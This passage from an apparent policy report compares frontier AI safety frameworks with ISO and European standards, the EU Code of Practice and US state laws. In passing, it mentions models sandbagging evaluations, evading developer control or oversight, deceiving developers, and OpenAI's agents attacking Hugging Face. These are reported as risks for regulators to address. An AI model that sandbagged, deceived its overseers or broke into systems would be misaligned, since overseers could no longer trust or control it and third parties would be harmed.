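ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. A committee of experts from these countries drafts each standard and seeks consensus, and the national bodies then vote on the text. ISO reviews each standard every five years.

European standards follow a similar route. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the first four steps: a request from the European Commission, drafting, an enquiry and a formal vote. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Their members are again the national bodies, and experts who want to take part apply through one of these. Commission officials attend as non-voting observers, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Companies take an active part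 in the drafting, but no company can change the finished text on its own, the way Anthropic can change its framework.

A company can also ask an independent auditor to certify it against some standards. The usual one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate shows that the auditor found the required processes in place, but it is weak evidence about any particular model. In the earlier example of the fifty practice networks, a company could hold a certificate whether its model retrieved two files or forty, as long as it had a proper process for handling the result.

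ISO 31000, on risk management in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, offer even less to check. Their titles describe them as guidelines and guidance, so they set no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

### Where frameworks and standards agree and differ

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares these two documents with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The memo, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a dozen or so other organisations, also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for writers of safety standards, and ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. It leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, because risk management is only one part of such a system.

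Both kinds of document set out the same basic sequence but differ in what each step involves. An organisation makes senior people responsible, looks for risks, analyses them, compares the results with a limit, reduces the risks and revises the process.

| Step, as the standards name it | What the standards ask for | What the frameworks usually contain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | Terms for judging how significant a risk is, based on likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds, mostly in words |
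| Risk identification | A broad search for foreseeable risks and their sources | A fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Risk analysis | Likelihood, consequences and the strength of existing controls, studied with several techniques | Mainly model evaluations, with some threat modelling |
| Risk evaluation | A comparison of the analysis with the criteria | A comparison of test results with the thresholds |
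| Risk treatment | A justified plan, and a check on the risk that remains | A set of safeguards, often attached to a threshold |

The frameworks are more specific about frontier AI than the general standards, which lack capability thresholds. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and tests more deeply if it finds them. Ziosi and colleagues found no such two-stage testing in Guide 51's detailed guidance on risk analysis. Google DeepMind tries to test a model with the kind of software that outsiders are likely to build around it. Some frameworks also provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address, and for testing by third parties, which risk-management standards rarely feature and ISO/IEC 23894 does not require.

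The standards are better at making an organisation explain its reasoning. They require it to define risk, record the limits of its knowledge, and give the people responsible enough resources. Most frameworks are vague about resources or omit them. ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the two devices could affect hazards. Anthropic and Meta also compare new models with earlier ones to decide which tests to run, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether either company examines the differences in this way. If a new model were only slightly better at answering biology questions but much better at using laboratory software, an old analysis could miss the more important change.

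Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do some of this work internally without describing it. SaferAI similarly gave the twelve frameworks low marks for risk analysis, but the two studies are not fully independent. Three of the people who wrote the memo worked at SaferAI, and one of them, Simeon Campos, led the paper from which SaferAI took its criteria.

### One requirement traced through both

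The difference is clearest in risk criteria, because they determine when an organisation has to act. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation setting these criteria should consider how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, combine them into a level of risk, and keep its measurements consistent. It should also consider how several risks might occur together or in sequence.

Aviation has a fully worked-out criterion. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is equivalent to one aircraft flying continuously for about 114,000 years. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets this limit. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only when both fail in the same hour, the chance of losing it is about one in ten billion per hour (1/100,000 × 1/100,000),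 which is within the limit.

In a safety framework, the same step usually produces a description of a situation to avoid. Anthropic said it modelled its safety levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, which Ziosi and colleagues considered one of the more explicit justifications in the five frameworks. OpenAI has two levels, "high" and "critical", for each type of risk. The frameworks generally do not connect such levels to likelihood or severity, so a reader cannot tell whether "high" in cybersecurity is as dangerous as "high" in biology.

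Suppose the company that set a threshold of twenty files on its practice networks also applied ISO/IEC 23894. It would have to estimate how much risk a model that reaches this threshold would pose outside the test. Its analysts might estimate that releasing the model without new safeguards would raise the annual chance of a billion-dollar attack from 2% to 3%, adding $10 million a year in expected damage. The company could then make the same estimate for its biology threshold and check whether the two thresholds are equally strict.

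These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues let developers take a qualitative or a quantitative approach, but ask them to explain that choice and justify their thresholds. Even if the estimate were perfect, ISO/IEC 23894 would not determine whether $10 million a year is too much. A company could follow the same steps whether it set its limit at $1 million or $1 billion. The aviation figure has force because it appears in guidance from a regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, whereas a general standard such as ISO 31000 contains nothing comparable.

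Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two approaches by keeping the frameworks' triggers and adding the reasoning that the ISO standards require. That would make thresholds easier to compare and criticise, though someone would still have to choose the limit.

### Standards with legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC draft at the European Commission's request. The Commission assesses each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains in its answers to common questions that public authorities would then have to prove that the product breaks the law. Providers can comply in other ways, but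 without this presumption.

Because of this legal effect, the Commission reviews harmonised standards strictly. Under its checklist, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Guidance alone cannot qualify as a harmonised standard, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Few of the company frameworks described earlier would come close to meeting these conditions.

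The Commission also considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality-management system that Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires, but ruled it unsuitable. It found basic differences between the standard and the Act in how they define risk and what their management systems are for. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the JRC points out that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. The AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects disabled applicants harms them, but it might pose little risk to the employer's objectives if few of them complain. The difference is at least as important for frontier AI, since most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the company.

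### Delays and the first finished standard

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023. Work went slowly, partly because committee members struggled to agree on what each new standard should cover, and in September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together. In June it replaced its request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which set a deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks later, that the drafters also missed.

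In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the wider working groups commented on them. A draft that passed the enquiry stage would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. This saves time, but a standard might be published before anyone has acted on a consumer group's sound objection.

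The speed-up came amid a dispute about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the process and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, but admitted that it had no official statistics and that the committee's online platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published that November, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent. A company can't rewrite a formal standard as easily as its own framework, but outsiders may know less about who influenced the standard's wording.

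The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality-management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering governance, documentation and control over an AI system from development to use. Providers who implement it are presumed to conform with Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. Unlike ISO 31000, it contains requirements that a provider can fail to meet. A provider that fails to meet them loses the presumption and has to show by other means that it complies with the law.

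EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, and it arrived more than three years after the first request. Meanwhile, the EU postponed the high-risk AI rules that the standards are meant to support. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the rules, originally due to apply from August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). Under the proposal, companies could sometimes use interim results to show compliance before a standard is finished.

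The remaining standards may not contain many fixed limits either. The JRC expected that drafters might be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and it wanted the standard to require providers to show that the ones they chose were appropriate. That requirement would still be stricter than most safety frameworks, which rarely justify their thresholds.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

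All ten areas in the request concern high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to the JRC's brief, the original request excludes the AI Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models. The 2025 version kept the same scope. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the standards apply to the tool. They do not cover how the model's developer should test whether the model can help with biological weapons, or when the developer should withhold a release.

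Extending these standards to frontier models would take more than a change of scope, because both the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the ISO approach to risk start from a system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that developers could begin with uses they know well, such as those inside their own company, and monitor released models to learn how others use them.

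Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models so that it could first test the EU's Code of Practice, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. We know of no later request for standards covering these models. Until such standards exist, frontier developers can follow the Code, but only a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity.

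## The European Union's Code of Practice

Until harmonised standards for frontier models exist, the EU relies on a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter probably covers frameworks and evaluations more fully than any other official text. Companies that sign the chapter must write a framework, test their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", bring in outside evaluators and report to a regulator. Some of these duties are specific enough that a breach would be clear. But each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, and the chapter sets no numerical standard for test quality.

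### What signing the Code does

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could have a significant impact across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

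Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

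The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list, but the Act's duties apply to them too if they offer such models in the EU.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Among the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung had worked on the GovAI grading rubric and Marta Ziosi on the comparison of frameworks with ISO standards, both described earlier. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced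 models.

### What a framework must contain

Commitment 1 requires each signatory to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the systemic risks from its models acceptable. The framework must contain a general description of the company's methods and seven other parts.

| Part | What the company must set out |
|---|---|
| Trigger points | When it will run lighter tests during a model's life, for example after a certain amount of training, and why |
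| Acceptance criteria | How it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers, and why |
| Safeguards | What protections it would need once a model reaches each tier |
| Forecasts | When it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that its models have already reached |
| Outside influence | Whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed, and by what process |
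| Responsibility | Who is in charge of assessing and reducing the risks |
| Updates | How it revises the framework and approves the revisions |

Much of this resembles what METR found in existing policies, although the forecasts are an addition. Commitment 2 also goes further than most policies did by requiring every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Anthropic's 2025 policy left out persuasion, but a signatory to the code has to assess manipulation.

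The Code also makes it harder for a company to revise its framework quietly. When a company changes the text, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days. The copy must include a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, so edits like those that Google DeepMind and xAI left unexplained would now need an explanation. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and record any occasion when it did not follow the framework. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

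The rules on responsibility are among the most concrete in the chapter. Under Measure 8.1, the AI Office presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other conditions, a board committee or another independent body oversees the risk, and the executive who monitors it, such as a chief risk officer, is not also responsible for research or products. Even these rules needed interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from 28 October, analyses Commitment 8 in light of EU law and practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

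### Each company sets its own limit

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the signatory must add safeguards, assess the risks again, and restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

To make this decision, the company defines risk tiers for each of the four named risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must then explain why using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

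None of these conditions determines where a company must set the limit. In the example of the fifty practice networks, a company could set its next tier at twenty files or at forty. Both tiers are measurable, and a model that retrieves eight files has reached neither. The AI Office could find the justification for forty unconvincing, but the Code contains no figure to compare forty with.

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. Critics had found such estimates missing from earlier frameworks. But the estimates can be qualitative, and one of the Code's examples is a risk score of "moderate". An outsider would struggle to show that such an estimate was wrong, whatever happened later.

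A company could also try to define acceptable risk by comparison with its rivals. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let the company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor is deploying a potentially unsafe one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains similar reasoning. Commitment 4 has no explicit exception of this kind, but a company could include one in the criteria it writes.

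The AI Office discussed these clauses with the Signatory Taskforce, a group it chairs to help signatories apply the Code consistently. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that the AI Office set strict requirements for evidence and procedure. These conditions narrow the exception, but neither article defines "exceptional". Several companies now compete closely at the frontier, so it may be normal for a company to have a rival with weaker safeguards.

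### The rule on rigour

In some respects, the Code is more specific about evaluations than about acceptable risk. Appendix 3 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. The glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines each part and gives examples of how a company might demonstrate it.

| Part | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine it | Large enough samples; statistical significance and power; repeated runs under different conditions; keeping test data out of training; detailed inspection of what the model did; blinding of human graders |
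| External validity | The result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied the environments are |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Peer review; replication by independent parties; giving the AI Office adequate data, code and documentation; using public interfaces, tools and technical standards |

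Statistical significance concerns how easily chance alone could have produced a result. Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

The test on the practice networks could fail on any of the three parts. If the model had seen some of the networks in training, its score would lack internal validity. Real companies have staff who watch for intruders, so if nobody defended the practice networks, the score might be a poor guide to real attacks. If another team used the same harness and settings and got a very different number of files, the result would not be reproducible.

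Read literally, "as accurate as scientifically possible" is a standard that few tests would meet. The examples are much looser. The glossary introduces them with phrases such as "may be shown by, e.g.", so no single method is compulsory. A company could omit statistical power and cite its repeated runs instead.

The rule also applies only to the full risk assessment, which a company must carry out before putting a model on the market and again after certain changes. The lighter tests at trigger points during development do not have to meet it. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for some time, relying on quick automated tests, unless the results made a fuller assessment necessary.

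External validity is especially hard to establish before release, because nobody yet knows how people will use the model. CADE reports that the AI Office explained at the July Taskforce meeting how companies could supplement their earlier tests with usage data. From such data, a company might learn that users had built a better harness than its testers had. This evidence would arrive too late to prevent the release, but the company could still restrict the model.

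### Elicitation, testers and outside evaluators

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. Testers must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the company's own risk scenarios, and must give the model tools and a harness equivalent to those it is likely to have in use. Elicitation methods include more computing time per answer, better prompts and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

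Under Appendix 3.4, the test team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests that a relevant PhD, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field would show this. The team needs adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, as appropriate, its internal calculations and its written reasoning. It also needs enough computing power and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. The Code does not define "adequate" access, though researchers have proposed several levels.

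The appendix comes closest to a numerical minimum in its guidance on evaluation time, under which at least 20 business days is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". An evaluator given five days could cite this against the company, though the company could still argue that its method needed no more.

Signatories must also have adequately qualified independent evaluators test the model. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. This definition does not settle whether an evaluator that earns a third of its income from one developer depends on that developer. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on such questions and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

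A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. In the first, it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. In the second, its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no difference that would make the new model materially riskier.

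The reference model can be one that went on the market before the Code appeared, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore avoid outside evaluation of a new model by comparing it with an older one that never went through the Code's full assessment. This is sensible if the new model is only slightly altered, but riskier if the benchmarks don't measure the capability that matters.

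The Code gives stronger protection to the outsiders who study models after release. Companies must give an adequate number of them free access and may not retaliate over their findings if the outsiders follow certain rules. A company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. SaferAI had found no commitment to non-interference in any of the twelve frameworks it scored.

### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

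Much of the chapter depends on three terms. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

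The definition of best practice gives the companies a large role in setting their own minimum, because best practice is whatever this small group accepts. The minimum rises if the group adopts better methods, but it could also fall if they all abandon an expensive method.

The state of the art is harder for companies to control, because academics and government institutes can also advance it. The Code requires evaluations, elicitation and risk modelling to be at least state of the art. Its recitals add that "appropriate" measures will often have to meet the same standard, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the Code doesn't name a body to decide what counts as state of the art. A company must record why it chose a method, and the AI Office can request that record. If the company and the AI Office disagreed about whether a method was out of date, they would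 probably have to argue from research papers and other companies' practice.

Such flexible terms are useful because a fixed number could soon be out of date, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its own. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted the Code reviewed about every two years, which is slow compared with the pace of the field. A reference to the state of the art stays current without a revision of the Code. But flexible terms also mean that a company can't know in advance exactly what will satisfy the AI Office, and an outsider can't easily show that a company has fallen short.

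The chapter does contain numbers elsewhere. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Its report on the model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Its security must protect against, among others, attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These figures concern deadlines, documents and security, but none of them determines how large a test must be or what result is too dangerous.

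The glossary's only explanation for the missing figures is that the way to show validity will differ between risks and methods. That is a sound reason for not fixing a sample size, as a trial of novices shows. Suppose that 10% of people complete a difficult biology task with only the internet, and that a company wants to know whether its model helps. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

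7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, the company needs about 196 people per group (7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01). To detect a rise to 40%, it needs about 29 (7.85 × 0.33 / 0.09). Any single number in the Code would be wasteful for one purpose or far too small for the other.

The argument is weaker for statistical power. The Code could have required every company to state the smallest effect that would worry it and to run a test with at least an 80% chance of detecting that effect. This rule would work for trials of any size, and an outsider could check it with a simple calculation. It would not suit open-ended testing, where nobody knows in advance what effect to look for, but the Code could have limited it to trials that compare groups.

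### A bioweapons evaluation under the Code

A hypothetical case shows how much the Code settles. A company places a model in its next biological risk tier if it "substantially" increases the success of people with basic scientific training. To test its model, the company gives sixty volunteers a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Thirty can use the model and the internet, and thirty can use only the internet. Six people succeed with the model and three without it. The company reports that the difference is not statistically significant, concludes that the model has not reached the tier, and releases it.

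| Stage | What the Code requires | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | "Appropriate" scenarios of how the harm could occur | Whether the attacker is a lone graduate or a well-funded team |
| Task | Evaluation methods suited to the model and the risk | Whether success at a harmless task predicts success with a real weapon |
| Sample | Internal validity, for example through a large enough sample | Whether thirty people per group are enough |
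| Elicitation | At least the skill of the relevant misusers | How much help volunteers get with prompts, and whether to fine-tune the model |
| Test team | Relevant expertise and adequate access, time and resources | Whether 20 business days are enough for a laboratory trial |
| Outside evaluation | Qualified, independent evaluators, unless an exception applies | Who counts as qualified and independent, and how much access they need |
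| Risk estimate | Probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Tier | A measurable tier that the model has not reached | How large an increase is "substantial" |
| Safety margin | A margin "appropriate" for the risk | How far below the tier the result must be |
| Release | Only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |

The company's conclusion is weak because a trial of this size would probably miss a dangerous effect. If the model really doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, the trial would have had only about a one-in-five chance of producing a significant result. The AI Office could reasonably say that the trial lacked internal validity. The company could answer that "large enough sample sizes" is only an example, that it also ran thousands of automated questions, and that other developers use trials of similar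 size. The outcome would depend on how strictly the AI Office interpreted the Code, and perhaps on a court.

A company would clearly violate the Code if it never assessed biological risk, defined no risk tier above its current model, or hid the trial from the AI Office. It would also violate the Code if it used no outside evaluators, having neither looked for any nor met the other exception. Its report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risk, explain how it elicited the model's abilities, and justify in detail why it considers the risk acceptable. In this case, the regulator would at least see the three successes and the six.

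The timing limits what the AI Office can do with that information. The company must supply the report by the time it puts the model on the market, but can sometimes supply the full version up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the model before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a "minimum standard of practice". That fits the steps and disclosures, but the company still decides which results are good enough for release.

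### What developers have reported about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published material with the elicitation rule in Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported relevant techniques for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Institute marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Mentioned".

Anthropic described giving its model tools in biology and cyber tests, improving prompts after studying failures, and testing versions without the usual refusals. OpenAI reported similar methods, but did not specify for some of them which evaluations they were used in. Google DeepMind reported using harnesses with loops where the model reviews its own work.

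The comparison also shows that "state of the art" specifies little. In some cyber tests, OpenAI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts, while Google DeepMind's cyber tests allowed between 10 and 50. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 46% chance of solving it within 12 attempts (1 − 0.95¹²) and about a 92% chance within 50. Both companies reported a recognised technique. The Code doesn't specify how many attempts are enough, beyond requiring testers to match the relevant misusers, some of whom could make a great many attempts.

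A blank entry does not prove a breach, because the comparison covers only what companies published and they may have done more in private. The models also date from 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules, and xAI is the only one of the five companies with blank entries that has signed the chapter. A full entry does not prove compliance either, since a company can list techniques without using them well. The AI Office can demand the underlying records, so it is much better placed to judge.

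### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for providers of these models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that departs from the Code can still try to show that it met its legal duties in another way.

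The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser and convened a panel of 60 independent experts. It has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider. It is uncertain whether this is enough. In 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit alone and warned that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

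The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act. In the bioweapons example, this power would let the regulator repeat a weak test instead of arguing about whether it was good enough.

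By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, which had drawn worldwide attention and included an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

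Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy. The signatories wanted the AI Office to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. None of these accounts, the latest dated 2 December 2026, reports a fine or a finding that a company's framework or evaluation fell short. Until the AI Office makes such a finding, companies have little evidence of how strictly it will interpret "appropriate" and "state of the art".

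## American laws and the White House accord

In the United States, the states have legislated first. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework that addresses ten topics, and to follow it. A state's attorney general can sue a company that violates its framework, but none of the laws sets how demanding the framework must be. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to independent audits. The accord has no legal force and does not specify what the auditors should test.

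### Who and what the state laws cover

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have since passed laws that closely follow it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says all three laws use the same core template.

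New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. The summary in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) describes that version as prohibiting deployments that pose risks of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article with a text that is close to California's and has no such prohibition. That prohibition would have been the closest thing to a performance standard in any of the three laws, although someone would still have had to decide how much risk was too much.

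All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious incidents, but the penalty clauses for these duties name only large developers.

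SB 53 requires a framework to address "catastrophic risk". The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition is more precise than most company frameworks about how severe a harm must be, but it doesn't specify a probability.

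It is also narrower than the EU's list of risks, omitting harmful manipulation and cyberattacks directed by a person. A model could therefore guide someone through breaking into all fifty practice networks in the earlier example and still fall outside the cyber part of the definition. Developers can choose to cover such attacks in their frameworks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
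|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
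| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Under the incident rules, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, that might not count either, unless someone was hurt, the damage reached the catastrophic level, or the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

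### Ten topics without a required level

The framework must first describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It must then describe how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds, applies safeguards based on the results, and reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also cover third-party assessments of risks and safeguards, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight.

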